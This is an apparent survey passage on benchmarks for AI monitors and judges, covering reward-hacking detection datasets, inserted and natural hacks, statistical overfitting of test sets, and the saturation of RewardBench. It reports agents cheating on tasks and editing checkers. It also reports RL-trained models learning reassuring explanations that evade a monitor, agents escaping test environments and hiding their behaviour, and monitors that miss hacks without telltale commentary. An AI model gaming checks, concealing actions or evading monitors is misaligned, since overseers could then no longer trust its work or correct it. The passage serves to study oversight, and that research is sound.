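The spontaneous runs are not a random sample either. METR found them through unusual scores, keyword searches and automatic classification, so it would probably have missed a hack with an ordinary score and no telltale words.

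### Eleven datasets in one format

In *RH-Detect*, Quan, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) combined MALT and ten other public datasets into one benchmark with 92,761 entries. They tested six monitors on 5,021 responses from six of the eleven sources. Qwen 3.5 Flash had the highest AUROC on the pooled responses, at 0.962.

MALT and TRACE, a dataset of coding sessions from the company Patronus AI, are the only two of the six sources in which agents use tools over many steps. The four strongest monitors with results for every source were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on these two than on the other four, mainly because they missed more hacks. Their detection rates were 25 to 28 points lower. GPT-5 Nano, the weakest monitor, was 9.4 points more accurate on MALT and TRACE because it raised far fewer false alarms there.

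The comparison can't isolate a cause because MALT and TRACE differ from the other sources in run length, tasks, kinds of hack and how people checked the labels. The sources also differ in whether anyone asked for the hacks. Quan and colleagues record this for each source but don't break down their main results by it. They also report how well one small monitor, Qwen3.5-4B, did on each source.

| Source | Material | How the hacks arose | AUROC of the small monitor |
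|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Hacking Prompts | Computing problems with the expected answers within reach | Prompted | 0.977 |
| Countdown-Code | Arithmetic puzzles with a checker the agent can edit | Unprompted | 0.969 |
| MALT | Software and research tasks with tools | Both | 0.881 |
| School of Reward Hacks | Short writing and coding tasks | Prompted | 0.869 |
| Realistic Reward Hacks | Coding problems and literary questions | Prompted | 0.745 |
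| TRACE | Coding sessions with simulated tools | Prompted | 0.716 |

The prompted sources include both the easiest and the hardest for this monitor, so prompting alone is a poor guide to difficulty. Countdown-Code, the only source made up entirely of unprompted hacks, is also easy for the stronger monitors, which classified at least 98% of its items correctly. But in every hack it contains, the agent removes the same check from the program that tests its answer, so a collection of unprompted failures can be as narrow as one produced by an adversary.

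The gap on long runs may be larger than these figures show, because Quan and colleagues excluded transcripts of more than 32,000 tokens. All of the excluded transcripts came from MALT, which lost 153 of its 572 runs.

Differences in detection rates between sources may also reflect differences in the tasks. In *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), monitors caught hacks by two groups of models at different rates, mostly because the models had hacked different tasks. To isolate the effect of prompting, testers would need the same agent to hack the same tasks both with and without being asked to.

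### Agents that describe their own hacks

Agents told to cheat tend to talk about it, and a monitor can catch them by reading what they say. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters. They added an instruction to computing tasks telling agents to look for ways to pass the automatic checks without solving the task as intended, which produced 3,632 hacks on 331 tasks. For comparison, they collected 2,352 ordinary successful runs without the instruction. They then used GPT-5.4 as the monitor to score three versions of every hack.

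| What the monitor saw | AUROC | Hacks caught at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| The complete record | 0.97 | 82% |
| The record without explicit mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
| Only commands and their results | 0.92 | 44% |

The monitor's detection rate almost halved, while AUROC fell by only 0.05. The agent's actions were the same in all three versions, so much of the monitor's success depended on the agent's commentary. A model that takes a shortcut unprompted may never describe it as a hack, in which case the 82% overstates how often this monitor would catch it.

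The exact size of the fall is uncertain because Bercovich and colleagues removed the commentary only from the hacks and left the threshold unchanged. If ordinary runs also look less suspicious without commentary, a lower threshold would have kept the false alarm rate at 5%, and the monitor would have caught more than 44% of the hacks. When Quan and colleagues removed the reasoning from both good and bad responses, the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash fell only from 0.977 to 0.950, and that of the small Qwen3.5-4B rose from 0.779 to 0.849.

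*Terminal Wrench* also includes 1,216 runs in which an agent given the cheating instruction solved the task properly. These would make good harmless test items, because a monitor that only recognises an agent looking for a hack would wrongly flag them. The 5% false alarm rate in the table doesn't include these runs.

### Inserting hacks into honest runs

A tester can avoid the agent's talkativeness by adding the hack afterwards. Li and colleagues did this for HackBench, another part of *Aligning Autoresearch*, which tests whether monitors can find hacks in long records of machine-learning research. They had hoped to collect natural hacks, but agents rarely hacked when their instructions forbade it. When they did, they used only a few methods, such as inventing results or reporting only the most favourable runs. The benchmark has 41 runs with natural hacks and 128 with synthetic ones.

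To make each synthetic item, the model GLM-5.2 took a real run and inserted commands that carried out a chosen type of hack. It then changed any later output that those commands would have affected. Two other models checked the result, and people decided the cases where those two models disagreed. To find natural hacks, GPT-5.6 Sol screened real runs, and people checked what it found.

Every run in HackBench contains a hack, and the monitor has to name the exact commands responsible. A typical run is over a million characters long and has 264 commands, only one of which is a hack. Claude Opus 5 did best, finding 73% of the hacking commands when averaged over the runs, and 70% of the commands it named were correct. Its combined score was 64.9 out of 100, compared with 61.5 for Meta's Muse Wonder and less than 53 for the other six monitors. GLM-5.2 wrote the synthetic hacks but came last, so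 writing them gave it no obvious advantage in finding them.

These scores pool the natural and synthetic runs, so they can't show whether performance on one carries over to the other. Since three quarters of the runs are synthetic, a monitor that scored 70 on those and 49 on the natural ones would average about 65. The scores also don't measure false alarms, because the benchmark has no honest runs.

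Each method of construction has its own bias. Inserted hacks have reliable labels, and their inclusion doesn't depend on a monitor noticing them. But the rest of a synthetic run comes from an agent that was working honestly, and an agent that decides to cheat probably plans and reasons differently from then on. The natural hacks are authentic, but only those that GPT-5.6 Sol flagged could enter the set. GPT-5.6 Sol is also one of the monitors under test, so any hack it missed during screening could not count against it.

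### Opportunities that nobody points out

Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, found a way to get reliable labels for hacks that agents choose by themselves. They gave agents text games and a simulated file system with planted opportunities to cheat. In the word-guessing game Wordle, for example, a hidden file contains the answer. The agent gets no suggestion to look for the file, and a program records whether the agent opens it.

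The 12 models in the study cheated in an average of 17.2% of their sessions across three games, with individual models ranging from 8.5% to 28.5%. They generally cheated more as the games became harder, and sometimes cheated even when the instructions forbade it. How often they cheated also depended heavily on the kind of opportunity. For example, GPT-5.4 never opened a hidden solution but exploited a planted bug in 28% of the sessions that contained one.

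The game's software applies the label, so it records a hack whether or not any monitor would have noticed it. Roth and colleagues measured the agents' behaviour, but a tester could run monitors on the same records and count the hacks they miss. However, the method detects only the hacks that its designers planted, and it counts opening the hidden file as cheating even if the agent was only exploring. Games are also very different from the work that most monitors oversee.

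### Incidents as test items

Incidents outside controlled tests are another source of natural failures. To turn one into a test item, investigators recover the session record, mark the overstepping action and cut the record there, so that the monitor gets only the information available to it at the time. They also need similar sessions in which nothing went wrong. The 52 overstepping actions in Anthropic's test of its coding monitor came from real use.

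OpenAI's report on a breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, describes events that could supply such items. In 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments and broke into other systems, including OpenAI's own. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026) adds that some tried to conceal their behaviour. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs beforehand and failed to act on them. The sessions that produced those signs would make valuable test items because the later breach showed how serious the signs were. But they would test only part of what went wrong, since a better monitor doesn't help if nobody acts on its alarms.

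Incidents that nobody detects never become test items. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 cases in which an agent knowingly exceeded its task and took steps to hide it. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents. That conclusion covers only known incidents, and an agent that had erased the evidence would have been much less likely to appear in the catalogue. Evidence that is in the record can also go unnoticed, as when o4-mini missed the altered clock.

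The resulting bias can be large. Suppose 60 conspicuous and 40 subtle incidents occur, and people discover 54 of the conspicuous ones and 4 of the subtle ones. A monitor that catches 95% of conspicuous incidents and 20% of subtle ones will score about 90% on a test made from the 58 known cases, but it detects 65% of all 100 incidents.

Developers can roughly estimate how many hacks they are missing by searching in two different ways. Suppose a monitor finds 40 hacks, a review of unusual scores finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The monitor found 20 of the review's 30 hacks, so it probably finds about two thirds of all hacks, which puts the total at about 60. The two lists together contain 50, leaving about 10 undiscovered. This assumes that being found by one method doesn't make a hack more likely to be found by the other. If subtle hacks tend to escape both, as seems likely, the true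 total is higher. A second method can also catch hacks that the first misses, as when METR's turned up a few obvious ones that the monitors had failed to flag.

### The case for natural samples

Critics object that mined sets give rare cases the same weight as common ones. A high success rate in eliciting hacks doesn't show how often users will encounter them, and a test with equal numbers of hacks and honest runs makes a monitor's alarms look far more reliable than they will be in use, where hacks are rarer.

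*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives an idea of how often failures arise unprompted. Its researchers used Claude Opus 5 to examine 8,600 real coding sessions. Of the sessions from a public dataset, 1.9% contained a severe case of an agent weakening monitoring or review without permission. A second model challenged every case flagged as severe, which removes false alarms but can't recover cases the first model missed.

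A monitor that matched the best MALT result for reward hacking would catch 87% of bad sessions with a 5% false alarm rate. In 10,000 sessions with 190 severe cases, it would raise about 165 correct alarms and 490 false ones, so only about 25% of its alarms would be correct. That share would be about 95% in a test with equal numbers of good and bad sessions.

The false alarm rate depends on which harmless runs the test includes. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) argues that the hardest harmless runs to judge are honest failures, which are far more common than hacking. An agent that makes an ordinary mistake can get a score that exceeds its real progress, as a cheating agent does. The ordinary runs in *Terminal Wrench* were all successes, so its false alarm rate doesn't cover such failures.

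The paper's results complicate the argument somewhat. A small monitor flagged honest failures only modestly more often than honest successes, so most of its false alarms came from its general unreliability. A more capable monitor met the researchers' standard on the same inputs. However, it described an unfamiliar exploit without recognising it as manipulation, an error that a larger sample of harmless runs would not have revealed.

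### The case for an adversary

Natural samples contain only what current models do under current conditions. METR suspects that agents could hide their intentions much better than those in MALT do. If so, even good results on MALT would overstate how well monitors work. A developer can't wait for a more capable model to hide its intentions in deployment if the first failure could be serious.

Unprompted failures also change once a monitor's verdict affects what a model learns. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on programming problems with a loophole that let it overwrite the tests. The model learned to use the loophole without being prompted or shown an example. The researchers then penalised it whenever a monitor flagged a hack, but most training runs still ended in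 hacking. Hacks with reassuring explanations, which the AI judge was more likely to miss, became more common.

A monitor's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it would work during training. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time, with random errors. These did at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy, because random errors gave the model no pattern to exploit. A sample of hacks from before the monitor was added to training would have been natural, but it would not have included many of the hacks that the monitor later had to catch.

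## How a fixed test set loses its value

A set of hacks collected before a monitor is added to the training loop is out of date once the model learns to evade that monitor. Test sets for overseers also lose value when no model is trying to evade anything. Suppose a judge is right on 60% of a fixed set of mined items when the set is released, and a year later its successor is right on 90%. The successor may be a better judge, but the score could also have risen for several less welcome reasons.

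A judge may score 90% on a fixed test set because its developers trained it on the items, or on others from the same search, and repaired those failures without improving much else. They may have tried many prompts and thresholds and kept the combination that scored highest, so the score is partly luck. The items may have accidentally leaked into the training data. Or the judge may have learned to catch the kinds of failure in the set, while the models it watches have begun to fail in ways that the set doesn't contain. Its remaining errors may also be mostly on items with wrong or disputed labels, in which case a higher score wouldn't show that the judge had improved.

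Three checks help separate these explanations. If new items from the same procedure are much harder for the judge than the old ones, the judge has adapted to the old items through training, tuning or a leak. If it does equally well on new and old items but badly on the failures of current models, the procedure is out of date. If experts agree with the judge on most of its remaining errors, the problem is incorrect labels.

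### Luck in choosing the best version

Suppose a developer writes 100 prompts for a judge, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and tests them all on the same 500 items. Sampling error gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or 1.8 points. The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning prompt should score about 84.5%, with the extra 4.5 points due to luck.

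Prompts for the same model tend to fail on the same items, which reduces the gain. If every pair of prompts has an error correlation of ρ, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Hossain and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.21 among ten different judges. At that correlation the winner would gain 4.0 points, and at 0.8 it would gain 2.0.

Small collections of rare failures are affected most. If ten monitors each truly missed 17% of overstepping actions, with independent errors, the best of them would appear to miss only about 9% on a set of 52 such actions, the number in Anthropic's test.

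In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate how much luck contributes to real rankings. They repeatedly draw a smaller random sample of a benchmark's tasks, rank the models on it, and record how far the winner's score on the sample exceeds its score on the full set. They then scale down the average excess to match the full number of tasks.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, two of 173 models shared first place with 79.2%. Xu and colleagues attribute 0.9 points of that score to luck. This is much less than 4.5 points, probably because most of the 173 models were too weak to win by luck and the strong ones tend to fail on the same tasks. But 7 of the 13 rises in the top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimated luck in the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points.

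As a check, Xu and colleagues picked winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scored them again on the other half. The winners' original scores were wrong by an average of 2.38 points, and the correction reduced this error to 0.73 points.

Keeping the items secret doesn't remove this kind of luck, which comes from having too few items. The gain from luck is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items, so halving it takes four times as many. In the example of 100 prompts, keeping the gain below 1 point would take about 10,000 items.

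### What repeated scoring gives away

The 100 prompts were a fixed list, but in practice developers see how the first few prompts scored before they write the next, so information about the test's labels leaks into the overseer.

This information can add up quickly, even when the guesses are random. Suppose someone submits 500 lists of random verdicts on 500 yes-or-no items, reverses every verdict in the lists that score below 50%, and takes a majority vote. The lists now average about 51.8% on these items, and combining their small advantages would give the vote a score of about 79%. On new items, the same procedure would be right only half the time. Keeping the best single list instead of taking a vote would give about 57% on the original items.

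In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) calculate how large the error in test scores can get. If someone chooses k classifiers in advance and tests them on n items, the largest error among the scores grows very slowly with k, in proportion to √(log k / n). If each choice can depend on earlier scores, the error of an ordinary leaderboard can grow in proportion to √k.

Their remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score only if it beats the best score so far by more than a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. Someone submitting random lists would learn nothing from most of them. With a margin of 2 points, the leaderboard can show at most about 50 improvements however many submissions it receives, so it can't reveal much about the labels. The error then grows at most in proportion to the cube root of log(k)/n.

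The Ladder assumes that a researcher only cares whether a model beats the previous best, which the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls the leaderboard principle. This assumption often doesn't hold for overseers. A developer may want to know how much accuracy a cheaper monitor loses, and the Ladder wouldn't show that.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) offers a more general method. The developer measures something on the training data, such as accuracy, and a program compares it with the value on the hidden test data. If the two are close, the program only confirms this. Otherwise, it returns a value with noise added. The number of questions it can answer safely grows exponentially with the size of the test set, as long as the developer doesn't overfit too many times.

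If all the feedback a developer has received from the test set fits in b bits, the developer could have seen at most 2^b different feedback histories, and so could submit at most 2^b different overseers next. The chance of a misleading score is therefore at most 2^b times what it would be for one overseer chosen in advance. Ten yes-or-no answers multiply that chance by at most 1,024. Publishing the verdict on each of 500 items reveals up to 500 bits, which makes the bound too loose to be useful.

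These guarantees are weak for tests of the size overseers usually get. With 100 submissions and 500 items, the Ladder's bound is about 21 points before its constant factor. The guarantees also assume that the items are independent draws from one distribution. If the items are mined, any such method can at best protect an estimate of how the overseer would do on more items from the same search.

### Training on the last round's failures

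Nie and colleagues collected three rounds of statements that fooled a language model and retrained models after each round. The table gives BERT's accuracy on each round's test items, which were separate from the training items. Guessing would give about 33%.

| BERT's training data | Round 1 test | Round 2 test | Round 3 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary data only | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| Ordinary data and round 1 | 44.2% | 32.6% | 29.3% |
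| Ordinary data and rounds 1 and 2 | 57.3% | 45.2% | 33.4% |
| Ordinary data and all three rounds | 57.2% | 49.0% | 46.1% |

The first zero was guaranteed, because every test item in round 1 had fooled that version of BERT. After two rounds of training, BERT did much better on the tests from those rounds but was still at chance on the failures that people found next. Someone with only the round 1 test would have seen the score rise from 0% to 57.3% and might have concluded that most of the problem was solved.

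RoBERTa's scores after two rounds drop even more sharply, from 71.2% on round 1 to 44.3% on round 2 and 20.4% on round 3. The selection of test items pushed the last score down, because people were trying to fool those same versions of RoBERTa in round 3. The retrained BERT had no part in round 3, so its 33.4% is better evidence that new failures remained. That evidence is still imperfect, because BERT and RoBERTa share many weaknesses and much of their training data, and because round 3 added new kinds of passages.

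Meanwhile, BERT's scores on two ordinary tests barely changed, falling from 91.3% to 90.9% on one and from 86.7% to 85.6% on the other. An ordinary test therefore can't replace the old rounds for checking whether past repairs have lasted, and only a new round can show how much is left to repair.

### RewardBench and its successors

Public test sets for reward models have gone through the same cycle. *RewardBench* (2024) gives a reward model a prompt with a better and a worse answer and checks whether the better one gets the higher score. Its 2,985 prompts cover chat, reasoning and safety, and include adversarial pairs from LLMBar.

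Within months the top scores were above 90%. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) introduced the 27-billion-parameter reward model that took first place, and acknowledged that the high scores could reflect either overfitting or better reward signals.

One possible cause of the high scores was that test prompts had leaked into the training data. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that 4,957 pairs in the Skywork training data overlapped with RewardBench prompts, and that the developers removed them for the next version. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) shows the large model's score going from 93.8 to 94.3 after the change. The overlap therefore doesn't seem to explain that model's high score, though a check for matching prompts could miss training data that resembles the test in other ways.

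In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested whether a reward model's RewardBench score predicts the quality of a language model trained with it. They took nine popular reward models with high scores and used each to train a copy of the same small language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then put the copies on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two anonymous answers, and collected 12,190 votes. Among these nine reward models, higher RewardBench scores correlated with worse performance by the trained copies.

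The copies trained with Skywork's two reward models scored 1173 and 1176 on the site's scale, compared with 1178 for the original model, so this training brought no detectable benefit. The best copy, trained with a reward model called Athene-RM-70B, scored 1216. Each score had a margin of error of about 10 points.

RewardBench may still have been useful despite the negative correlation among nine top models. The models' scores were close together, so small differences could reverse their order, and a wider range of reward models might have shown a positive correlation. The experiment also used only one base model and one training method.

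Staleness may not be the whole explanation either. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found in *RewardBench 2* that a high-scoring reward model can train another model poorly if the two come from different model families. The same was true of high scores on other benchmarks, including their own new one. But a difference in family can't explain the result for the smaller Skywork model, because its developers had built it from the same model that Frick and colleagues trained.

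Frick and colleagues used the same experiment to choose better measures for their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). A reward model's accuracy on its weakest categories predicted the outcome of training better than its average accuracy did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They attribute this to the language model's ability to exploit any weak area of the reward model during training. However, they compared many measures on the same nine reward models. The best of a dozen independent measures with no predictive value would reach a correlation of nearly 0.6 by chance, so 0.80 probably overstates the true correlation.

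By May 2025, Wang, Zeng and colleagues considered RewardBench no longer relevant for the best reward models (*HelpSteer3-Preference*, 2025). Top scores had passed 95%, and some items gave away which answer was correct. In mathematics, for example, the correct answers put the result in a box, while the wrong ones put it under a heading. GPT-4 had supplied some of the labels, which favoured reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

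They recommended RM-Bench as a replacement, a newer test on which the best existing model scored 70.1% overall and 56.1% on the hardest part. Two months later, a new Skywork model trained on 40 million preference pairs scored 96.0% overall. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists the model's score on the hardest part as 93.5%. These scores left little room to measure further improvement on the test.

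Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to stay useful longer. About 70% of its 1,865 prompts are real, previously unreleased user requests. On most items, the reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four. Leading models scored at least 20 points lower than on the first version.

Part of that drop comes from the format. A model that ranks the right answer above any single wrong one 95% of the time would rank it above all three wrong ones only about 86% of the time (0.95³), if its errors were independent. So the change in format could account for roughly 9 of the 20 points even if the material were no harder.

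Malik and colleagues also trained their own reward models without targeting either version of the benchmark. Scores on the two versions agreed more closely for these models than for other developers' models. Malik and colleagues suggest that some developers had tuned their models to the first version.

The new benchmark predicts how well reward models perform in some uses. Across 113 reward models, the score correlated at 0.87 with how well the reward model picked the best of 16 answers. For training, the score was useful mainly for ruling out weak reward models. Among those that scored between 49.8 and 68.5, a higher score made little difference to the trained model.

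Models have since come closer to the maximum score on some parts of RewardBench 2 than on others. The best model in the original paper averaged 84.1, with 98.4 for staying on topic and 96.7 for safety, but only 66.3 for following precise instructions. A larger training set raised that model's average to 86.5 by July 2025. In June 2026, *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) reported 81.9 for precise instructions, so the room for improvement is shrinking on the hardest part too.

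Researchers have also begun to use the benchmark itself to develop judges. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) sets aside 100 cases from each of five categories for improving a judge's instructions and tests on the rest. This split is sound, but it leaves only 60 test cases in the precise-instructions category, where a score of 80% has a standard error of about 5 points. A judge developed this way also has an advantage over one that has never seen the benchmark, so their scores aren't directly comparable.

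### Failures that the set never contained

A test can stay secret and difficult but still become irrelevant because the models under oversight have changed. For example, in *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), judges compared records of how two models had solved the same easy tasks, and the researchers used the verdicts to predict how the models would do on harder ones. Judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which came out in early 2025 and solved problems in a different style.

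*Post-Audit Mirage* (Behera and Payal, 2026) shows why even careful use of an old test can't fix this. Behera and Payal built 272 pairs of simulated deployments, one safe and one harmful, with identical pre-release records. Any rule that sees only the record must treat both deployments the same way. If it approves or rejects 80% of the time and abstains otherwise, it must be wrong at least 40% of the time for at least one of the two deployments. Methods for safely reusing a test don't help, because the test never contained the information needed to tell the deployments apart.

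Fresh outcomes can supply that information, though slowly when failures are rare. Behera and Payal also built a monitor that records harm after release, separately for each group of users. With up to 20,000 observations per deployment, it met their standard for telling safe from harmful in all 272 pairs. In a harder experiment, it met the standard in only four of 18 combinations of conditions. It took longer to reach a decision when groups were rare, differences were small or data were missing.

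Defences against attacks go out of date in the same way. A defence that withstands a fixed list of known attacks may do much worse against people who adapt to it. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) note in *EvalSafetyGap* that the measured success rate depends on what the attackers are allowed to do and how many attempts they get.

### Saturation and disputed labels

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, checked 60 language-model benchmarks for saturation. For each, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the sampling error of that gap. They turned this ratio, R, into an index, e^(−R²), which is 1 when the top five are tied and close to 0 when the gap is several times the error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of at least 0.7, which counts as high saturation.

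That count depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculated sampling error. To keep very large tests from dominating, they treated a test with n items as if it had only √n. For example, if the best model scores 95% on a 2,500-item test and the fifth best scores 93%, treating the test as having 50 items gives an index of 0.84, which is high. Using all 2,500 gives about 0.0001. When they recalculated with the full number of items, more than 80% of the benchmarks moved to a different level on their five-level saturation scale, though the order of the benchmarks changed little.

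Age and size were the best predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9% were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old, but this difference could be due to chance. Larger tests had lower saturation indexes, partly because the formula depends on sampling error, which is smaller for larger tests. Private benchmarks did no better than public ones, but only four of the 60 were private, so this is weak evidence about whether secrecy helps.

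Saturation may mean that the best models have mastered a skill, if the test is valid and the skill is well defined. Confirming this requires examining the remaining errors, because wrong labels account for a larger share of them as scores rise. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 benchmarks. They also mention OpenAI's finding that many of the SWE-bench Verified tasks that models often failed had tests that rejected correct solutions.

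### Where reuse does little harm

The theory of test reuse describes the worst case, and ordinary competitions seem to stay far from it. Blum and Hardt applied the Ladder to real submissions from a contest on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine-learning competitions. The submissions had overfit so little that the Ladder's leaderboard didn't differ significantly from the ordinary one. A later review of more than 100 Kaggle competitions also found little overfitting.

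In 2019, researchers followed the original procedures as closely as they could to collect new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two image datasets that had been in use for years. Models were less accurate on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet, but their ranking hardly changed. The researchers attributed the drop to the new images being slightly harder, rather than to years of reuse.

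Part of the reason is that ImageNet's usual test has 50,000 pictures, so the best of 100 equally good models would gain only about half a percentage point by luck. Models trained on the same pictures tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces that gain further. Most developers were also looking for generally better methods and had no reason to extract the test's labels.

These reassuring results should carry over to a large random sample of an overseer's ordinary work, if developers don't train on it and only want to know which overseer is better. They carry over poorly to a few hundred mined items that developers also use for repairs. They are also less reassuring for a developer who needs an actual error rate, because an 11-point drop that doesn't change the ranking could still be serious for a monitor whose alarm threshold depends on the old figure.

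### What each remedy repairs

Hiding the test items prevents deliberate training on them and most leaks. It works best if developers also get only limited feedback, as with the Ladder, because repeated scores can reveal hidden labels. But it also prevents outsiders from checking the labels. If the overseer runs on its developer's servers, every test sends the items to the developer.

A reserve of untouched items gives an unbiased score for a prompt that was chosen partly because it got lucky. The developer chooses among the 100 prompts on one set of 500 items, then scores only the winner on another 500. The winner's expected score on the second set is 80%, its true accuracy. This is simple and takes little extra work, but the reserve gives a fully independent result only once, because if the developer dislikes the score and changes the prompt, the reserve has become part of the tuning.

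New rounds of mining reveal failures that the old items don't cover, but they take many hours of work. Writers in the third round of Adversarial NLI took an average of 284 seconds per confirmed error, so the round's 1,200 test items represent about 95 hours of writing, not counting the time spent checking labels. Ziegler and colleagues measured 26 minutes per failure for their final classifier, and at that rate 1,200 items would take 520 hours. Each failure takes longer to find as the overseer improves, and mining can stall or produce many wrongly labeled items. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* expresses doubt that such updates can keep pace with new models.

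Some ways of refreshing a test set take less work. Frick and colleagues can replace the 16,038 human preferences in PPE with newer votes from Chatbot Arena at any time. New votes keep the prompts current and reduce the effect of leaks, but they record which answer people liked, which may not be the correct one.

Saturated items may also still be informative. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* had judges compare how models solved easy tasks, and predictions for harder tasks based on these comparisons had about a fifth of the error of predictions based on scores alone. Comparing solutions isn't reliable enough to replace new items, because in mathematics and science it failed to beat the simple prediction in four of ten periods. A similar approach for overseers could check a judge's explanation as well as its verdict, which the expert notes in *FindTheFlaws* make possible.

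Bringing in a new adversary guards against an overseer that has only learned the previous adversary's habits. Apollo's unseen attacks on Anthropic's coding monitor served this purpose. But the new adversary may be more or less skilled than the last, so a change in the fooling rate is hard to interpret unless the new adversary also attacks the old overseer.

Every refresh of a test set makes its new scores harder to compare with earlier ones. The best solution is to run the old overseer on the new items, but its developer may have withdrawn it. Testers can prepare for this by keeping some items the same in every release. Suppose last year's overseer got 82% of 200 shared items right and this year's gets 88%. If their errors are independent, the 6-point difference has a standard error of 3.6 points, which is too large to show an improvement. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take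 about 2,500 shared items. The shared items also have to stay hidden, and none should be chosen because one of the two overseers got it wrong.

Dating each release helps with leaks of test items into training data. LiveBench, which Ulurmak and Kurban describe as a response to contamination, takes its questions from recent sources. An overseer can't have trained on items written after its training ended, so a much lower score on those items may mean that earlier ones leaked, though the later items may just be harder. For a mined set, each release should also name the overseer that the adversary attacked, because the set will understate the ability of that overseer and closely related models.

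Akhtar and colleagues recommend that builders decide in advance when to revise or retire a benchmark, for example when the best systems become statistically indistinguishable. If the best overseers tie, that is a reason to investigate before retiring the test set. Experts can recheck the labels on the items the overseers still get wrong, and a new adversary can spend a fixed number of hours looking for failures. If the adversary soon finds serious ones, the set needs a new round of collection. If the remaining errors are mostly due to wrong labels, developers can no longer use the set to rank the best overseers, but they can correct the labels and keep using it to check that an update hasn't brought back an old failure.
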